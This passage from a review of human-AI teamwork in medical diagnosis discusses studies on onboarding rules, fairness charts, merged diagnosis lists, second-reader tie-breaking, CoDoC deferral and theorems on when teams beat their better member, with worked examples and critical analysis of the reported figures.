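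In a later method, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, collect that information first and then write the rules automatically:

1. Some people do the task without AI, which shows where they are accurate. Others do it with the AI but without training, which shows when they tend to rely on it.
2. For each case, the software compares the person's answer with the AI's to find which one to follow.
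3. It searches for a region of similar cases in which the same choice is nearly always right. The region must be neither too small nor too large, and following the rule must improve on what people already do. The software adds regions one at a time.
4. A language model describes the cases in each region. The software then looks for counterexamples inside and outside the region, and the language model uses them to correct its description.
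5. New users learn the resulting rules before they start work.

Step 3 makes a comparison with what people already do, so that the method doesn't teach them what they already know. If users already ignore the AI on blurred pictures, a rule telling them to ignore it doesn't help them.

In Mozannar and colleagues' study, the training improved teams' accuracy by 5.2% when they looked for traffic lights in unclear road images, but had no effect when people answered multiple-choice exam questions. On those questions, showing people the software's advice about when to use the AI, without any training, made them less accurate. The study shows that this kind of training can work, but not that it usually will.

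### Showing bias at the moment of decision

Another approach is to show users how unequally an AI treats different groups each time they make a decision. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix et al., 2026) tested this on parole decisions, not medical ones. The researchers asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole, using profiles based on real US defendants. They altered the data so that Black and white men and women had the same criminal histories and reoffended equally often.

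Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased, against which ethnic group, and which features contributed to the bias. For each participant, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates and between men and women:

| | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI (16 decisions) | With AI and chart (32 decisions) |
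|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Average gap expected from luck alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the gaps between groups shrank by more than half. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer, but the last row of the table, which is not from their paper, suggests a simpler explanation.

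Someone who makes eight decisions judges only four candidates of each race. A fair person could easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. The researchers counted gaps in either direction as positive, so these chance gaps did not cancel out when they averaged across participants. The last row shows the average gap for people who are right 60% of the time in every group. This average falls as the number of decisions rises, much as the reported gaps do.

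Daish and colleagues say the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect in a simulation they ran beforehand. That result is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions in each condition could settle the matter.

The charts could not have helped people spot bad recommendations, because the researchers generated both the charts and the recommendations artificially, and the AI was right half the time whether the chart showed strong or weak bias. An accurate chart for a real AI might be more useful.

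Extra detail can also persuade people without informing them. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on technical specifications. When people could see that the two assessments agreed, they followed the AI more often, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

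### What a description needs to work in a clinic

None of these experiments tested clinicians using a medical AI. Doctors might make better use of a description than online workers did, because they know more about the task and have more reason to care. But a description can help them only if three conditions hold.

The developer must first know which patient groups the AI performs worse on. Even the large study of the cardiac amyloidosis AI barely established that it performed worse in the heaviest patients. Software that searches for regions of poor performance can also flag some by chance, so developers should confirm each one on new patients before telling clinicians about it.

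They also have to choose the right error rate to report. The amyloidosis AI missed a larger share of cases in the heaviest patients, but its negative results were wrong about as rarely for them as for lighter patients. A doctor who heard only about the missed cases might test every heavy patient whom the AI clears, while one who heard only how rarely negative results were wrong might test none. The error rate among negative results is more relevant to a patient who has just received one, provided that the disease is about as common in the doctor's clinic as in the study.

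Second, the description must stay accurate when the software changes. Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy on group B from 70% to 95%, the same as on group A. A clinician who follows the old description and keeps overriding the AI on group B stays at 93% overall, but would reach 95% by accepting every recommendation. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair AI. Developers can correct on-screen text when they release an update, but rules that clinicians learned in training are harder to replace.

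Third, the clinician must be more accurate than the AI on the patients the warning covers. The primary-care physicians in Groh's study were far less accurate than the AI on dark skin and already seemed to reject too many of its correct suggestions. Even if the AI had been somewhat weaker on dark skin than on light, telling them so would probably have made them less accurate.

A useful description would therefore compare the AI with the clinicians who use it, as Mozannar's methods do, and recommend whichever is more accurate for that kind of patient. If neither is accurate enough, it should recommend a further test or a specialist's opinion.

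## Combining independent judgements from clinicians and AI

The remedies so far all leave the clinician to decide when to follow the AI. A hospital could instead have the clinician and the AI judge each case separately and combine their answers with a fixed rule. The clinician would need to be good at diagnosis but would not need a mental model of the AI.

Separate judgement also prevents some of the mistakes described earlier. A language model cannot repeat a physician's ideas if it is never given them, and a radiologist who never sees the AI's output cannot count the same evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that when a person and an AI rely on much the same evidence, such double counting can make the team less accurate as the AI becomes more capable.

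### Merging lists of diagnoses

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined physicians' and language models' answers to 2,133 written cases. The physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list, to an online platform, the Human Diagnosis Project. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each ranked the five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

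Different people may use different words for the same disease, so the researchers looked up every answer in SNOMED CT, a medical terminology that gives all the synonyms for a condition a single code. This matched 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. A language-processing program assigned the rest to the condition with the closest meaning. Each diagnosis then received a score:

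score = Σ (weight of each diagnostician who listed it ÷ the rank they gave it)

Suppose two physicians and a model have equal weights. One physician ranks gout first and a skin infection second, the other ranks a joint infection first and gout second, and the model ranks pseudogout first and gout second. Gout scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, while the joint infection and pseudogout score 1 each. Gout comes first in the merged list, although only one of the three ranked it first.

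The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested the method on the rest. A correct diagnosis increased a diagnostician's weight, and increased it more when others in the group were wrong. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases. Equal weights usually worked slightly less well, but mixed groups still generally outperformed individual physicians and models.

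The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was missing from a list. The last two rows follow from the published rates and are roughly the lowest rates that merging the two lists could achieve.

| | Correct diagnosis missing |
|---|---|
| One physician | 49% |
| One model | 34% to 54% |
| Five physicians, merged | 22% |
| Missing from both one physician's list and the best model's | 24% |
| Missing from both the five physicians' list and the best model's | 15% |

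Groups that combined physicians and AI models were the most accurate. Four of the five models did better than the average physician, yet adding a single physician's answer improved all five. The five models combined outperformed 85% of physicians, and adding physicians improved that group too. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. The mixed groups achieved complementary performance without anyone having to decide whom to trust.

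Merging works because wrong diagnoses tend to differ. SNOMED CT contains more than 83,000 disorders, and a physician and a model that are both wrong seldom name the same one. Each wrong diagnosis therefore gets few points, while the right one gets points from every physician or model that lists it. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so a second model was more likely than a physician to add points to the first model's wrong diagnosis.

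However, the physicians and models tended to make mistakes on the same cases. One physician and the best model both missed the diagnosis in 24% of cases, compared with the 17% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Shared errors can remove much of the benefit of combining opinions. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), majority voting among people without AI raised accuracy from 67.8% to 70.5%, but would have raised it to 75.6% if their mistakes had been independent.

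The benefit may also be smaller with current models. Adding physicians helped the best model least, and today's models are much stronger than any of these five. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for educational value and left out many routine ones, so Zöller and colleagues describe the gains they measured as an upper bound on what to expect in practice. They did not test whether merging helps all patient groups equally. If physicians and models share a bias against some patients, merging their answers could reinforce it.

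### A second clinician to settle disagreements

Merging judgements needs several opinions or a record of past accuracy. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler procedure for yes-or-no decisions, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice, decides.

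The researchers simulated this procedure with 41,809 decisions from ten existing datasets and compared it with ordinary AI advice. Four datasets were medical. The others included the beer, book and hotel reviews from earlier experiments, as well as faked videos, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten, by 0.3 to 6.7 percentage points, and by 4.5 points overall. The medical results were:

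| Task | Gain over AI advice (95% range) | Cases needing a second clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, 109 clinicians | 3.3 points (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 points (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Colonoscopy, 10 experts | 2.2 points (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Colonoscopy, 11 less experienced doctors | 1.1 points (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |

The gain comes from how each method settles disagreements. Averaged across the ten datasets, the first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases:

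| | Right after AI advice | Right after a second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong (21% of cases) | 34% | 71% |
| First person right, AI wrong (13% of cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who receive advice tend to keep their first answer, whether or not it is right. A second person has no first answer to defend, so they side with the AI more often. This helps overall because the AI was right in most disagreements. By these figures, disagreements that end in the right answer make up about 17.5% of all cases with advice and about 21% with a second person.

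But always siding with the AI would also be right in 21% of cases, so on average the procedure seems to have done about as well as the AI alone. It makes better use of people than advice does, but that doesn't guarantee complementary performance.

Whether it beats the AI depends on how good the people are. If all mistakes are independent, the final answer is right when both clinicians would be right, or when only one would be and the AI is right too:

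accuracy = *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*

where *h* is each clinician's accuracy and *a* is the AI's. In the earlier worked example, the clinician was 85% accurate, and the AI was 95% accurate on group A and 70% on group B. The procedure would be right on 96.5% of group A and 90.1% of group B, or 95.2% overall. That beats the 93% ceiling for a clinician who knows exactly which group to override, and here nobody needs to know that group B exists.

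With clinicians who are 85% accurate, the procedure beats any AI that is less than 97% accurate. With clinicians who are 70% accurate, it beats only AIs that are less than about 84% accurate. All of these figures assume that the judgements are independent. If the second clinician made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the result would always match the first clinician's answer, and accuracy would fall to 85%.

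When the AI was wrong, the second person was right 47% of the time. This suggests that real mistakes overlap, since many of those cases were evidently hard for people too. Compared with advice, the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong and 10.4 points more accurate when it was right. If those averages held within a patient group, the procedure would be more accurate than advice as long as the AI was wrong about less than 47% of the group.

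The comparison somewhat favours the procedure, which sometimes uses two people while advice uses only one, so some of the gain may come from the extra person. It also depends on who that person is. The least accurate third of participants did 17 points better with the procedure than with advice when paired with someone from the most accurate third, but slightly worse when paired with another low performer. A hospital could therefore reserve its senior doctors for disagreements, but it should not expect much benefit where nobody is skilled. On the fake hotel reviews, which people judged little better than chance, some groups who saw the AI's answer along with its stated accuracy or a heatmap did better than the procedure.

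### A rule that decides who decides

A hospital can also give each case to either the AI or a clinician. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, developed a system called CoDoC for this purpose, and *Nature Medicine* published a later version in 2023. It works with an existing AI and needs no access to the images:

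1. The hospital collects past cases with three pieces of information: the AI's confidence that disease is present, the clinician's own opinion, and the true diagnosis.
2. CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each level of confidence. It smooths these estimates across similar levels, because few cases have exactly the same score.
3. It finds the range of scores where the clinician does better, usually in the middle.
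4. For a new patient, it accepts the AI's answer if the score is outside that range. Otherwise, a clinician decides without the AI.

The developers can adjust the rule to find more disease or to raise fewer false alarms. When they set it to reduce false alarms on mammograms from 25,856 British women, the results were:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
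| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Two radiologists, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to that whole process | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last version improved only slightly on the standard British process, but it cut readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. On American mammograms, with another developer's AI, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%.

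CoDoC worked less consistently on chest X-rays from people being screened for tuberculosis in Bangladesh. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three commercial AIs but gave no significant improvement for the two strongest. Dvijotham and colleagues then trained the rule on the test cases, which would not be a fair evaluation, to find the most it could achieve. Even then, the rule barely improved on those two AIs, so no rule based on their confidence scores alone could have helped much.

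#### Whether one rule suits every patient

CoDoC uses no information about patient groups, but it can sometimes compensate indirectly when the AI performs worse for one group. Among British women over 70, the AI raised significantly more false alarms than the first radiologist. CoDoC deferred more often for these women, presumably because more of their scores fell in the uncertain range. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but the radiologist alone still did better.

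The rule fails a group when the AI is confident and wrong. Suppose 95% of patients with a certain high score belong to group A, where the AI is right 97% of the time, and 5% belong to group B, where it is right 70% of the time. The AI's average accuracy at that score is nearly 96%, so a rule that compares this with the clinician's 85% accepts the AI's judgement for everyone. Patients in group B then get 70% accuracy instead of 85%. The biased pneumonia model in Jabbour's study, which gave every patient over 80 a high score, could cause this failure.

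A separate rule for each group would solve the problem if there were enough data. CoDoC's British training set had 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers. A group with a twentieth of those cancers would have only about 12, too few to estimate reliably how often the AI and the radiologist miss cancer at each score.

### Checking whether errors overlap

Merging, tie-breaking and deferral all need cases that one member gets right and the other gets wrong. The audit that Amoei and colleagues propose would count them before a hospital adopts a model. Their invented example of 1,000 cases breaks down as follows:

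| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The shared errors are 2.1 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. Amoei's group suggest rejecting a model if this ratio is above a limit such as 1.2, with a stricter limit where an error could cause serious harm. They also recommend repeating the audit once clinicians start using the model, and after every major update, because the overlap in errors may grow.

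A hospital could fill in the same table for each patient group and use the model only for groups where it adds something, but small groups would have too few cases. A group with 5% of the patients would have 50 cases in this audit. If the true rate of shared errors were 1.5%, there would be a 47% chance of finding none in those 50 cases, and finding none would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The hospital would have to review about 400,000 patients to get 20,000 cases from the group, and an audit of that size would still often reject an independent pair.

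The suggested limit may also be too strict. In Zöller's study, one physician and the best model missed the same diagnosis about 1.4 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. They would fail the audit, yet their merged answers were more accurate than either's alone. A hospital could instead measure the share of all cases in which the clinician is right and the model is wrong, which is 6.0% in the example. An audit of 1,000 cases would put the true figure between about 4.7% and 7.6%. For the group of 50, the range would be about 2% to 16%, too wide to show whether the group needs a different rule.

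### What the theory can guarantee

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, examine how much the errors of a team's two members can overlap if the team is to outperform its better member. They measure overlap by correlation, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both members err on exactly the same cases. According to their theorem, a rule based only on the members' answers and confidence can beat the better member if the correlation is below a threshold, but no such rule can if it is above. When errors overlap heavily, both members are unsure in most of the cases where they disagree, so their confidence gives little help in choosing between their answers.

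The theorem assumes a particular statistical relationship between confidence and accuracy, and it doesn't apply when a doctor and an AI reach a new answer through discussion. In image-labelling tests, pairs with a correlation below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average, while pairs above it had no measurable gain. But a hospital can't use the published formula as a cut-off, because it is exact only for members who are barely better than chance. For two members who are each 80% accurate, it gives a threshold of 3.2, although a correlation can't exceed 1.

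Correlation also ranks the overlap in errors differently from the audit's ratio. The pair in Amoei's example has the worse ratio, but its errors have a correlation of only about 0.10 because both members are usually right. The correlation for Zöller's physician and best model is about 0.30.

A hospital can't choose a rule for combining judgements from low correlation alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider team members whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among patients a member gives a 40% chance of disease, 40% have it. They prove that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the least accurate member, unless it always follows the same member except when another is completely certain.

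An invented example with 100 patients shows how this can happen:

| Patients | Clinician's probability | AI's probability | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

Both members are calibrated, and each is right about 70 patients. They disagree about 20 patients, none of whom has the disease. A rule that follows the more confident member would diagnose disease in all 20, so it is right about only 60 patients. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. A hospital with past records of both members' answers could see this pattern and diagnose disease only when both members do, which would be right for 80 patients.

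According to Peng and colleagues, the theorem's limit can be avoided if the members' mistakes are independent, or if there are data on how their answers relate to each other and to the truth. CoDoC and Zöller's weights are both learned from such data. Berger's procedure doesn't use them, so its success depends on which cases each member happens to get wrong in a given task.

Even with data, choosing between people's and AI's judgements may not improve on the better of the two. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested rules for making this choice on 3,957 questions, most of them about judging AI behaviour. AI alone was right on 65.3% and groups of three people on 62.5%. Always choosing correctly between them would have scored 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, the best rule for each combination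 scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better member of the pairing. The tasks were not clinical, but the results show that a large possible gain can be hard to achieve.

### Costs and objections

Berger's procedure would take more staff time in a hospital where one doctor reads each case with AI advice, because a second clinician had to judge between a fifth and a third of cases in the medical datasets. This could be difficult at night or in a small clinic. A screening programme that already uses two readers could save time instead. CoDoC saves even more time, but only by letting the AI decide many cases alone, which some hospitals or regulators may not allow.

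None of these studies tested the three methods on patients. The researchers combined answers that people had already given to written cases, stored images or videos. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the work on CoDoC as purely theoretical for this reason. Doctors might behave differently if they knew how the hospital would use their answers. For example, a first reader might take less care if someone else would settle any disagreement, and a second reader who knew that a case was disputed might order more tests.

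Clinicians may also object to being outvoted. Under a fixed rule, an AI and a colleague who has seen only the record could overrule a doctor who has examined the patient and may know something the record omits. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a summary of Zöller's study, acknowledges that it is uncertain whether staff and patients would accept such systems.

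A hospital could let the doctor overrule the combined answer, but the doctor would then have to judge when to trust it, as with any other AI advice. Zöller's group suggests giving physicians the merged list as a recommendation and leaves it to future experiments to test whether this makes their final diagnoses more accurate.
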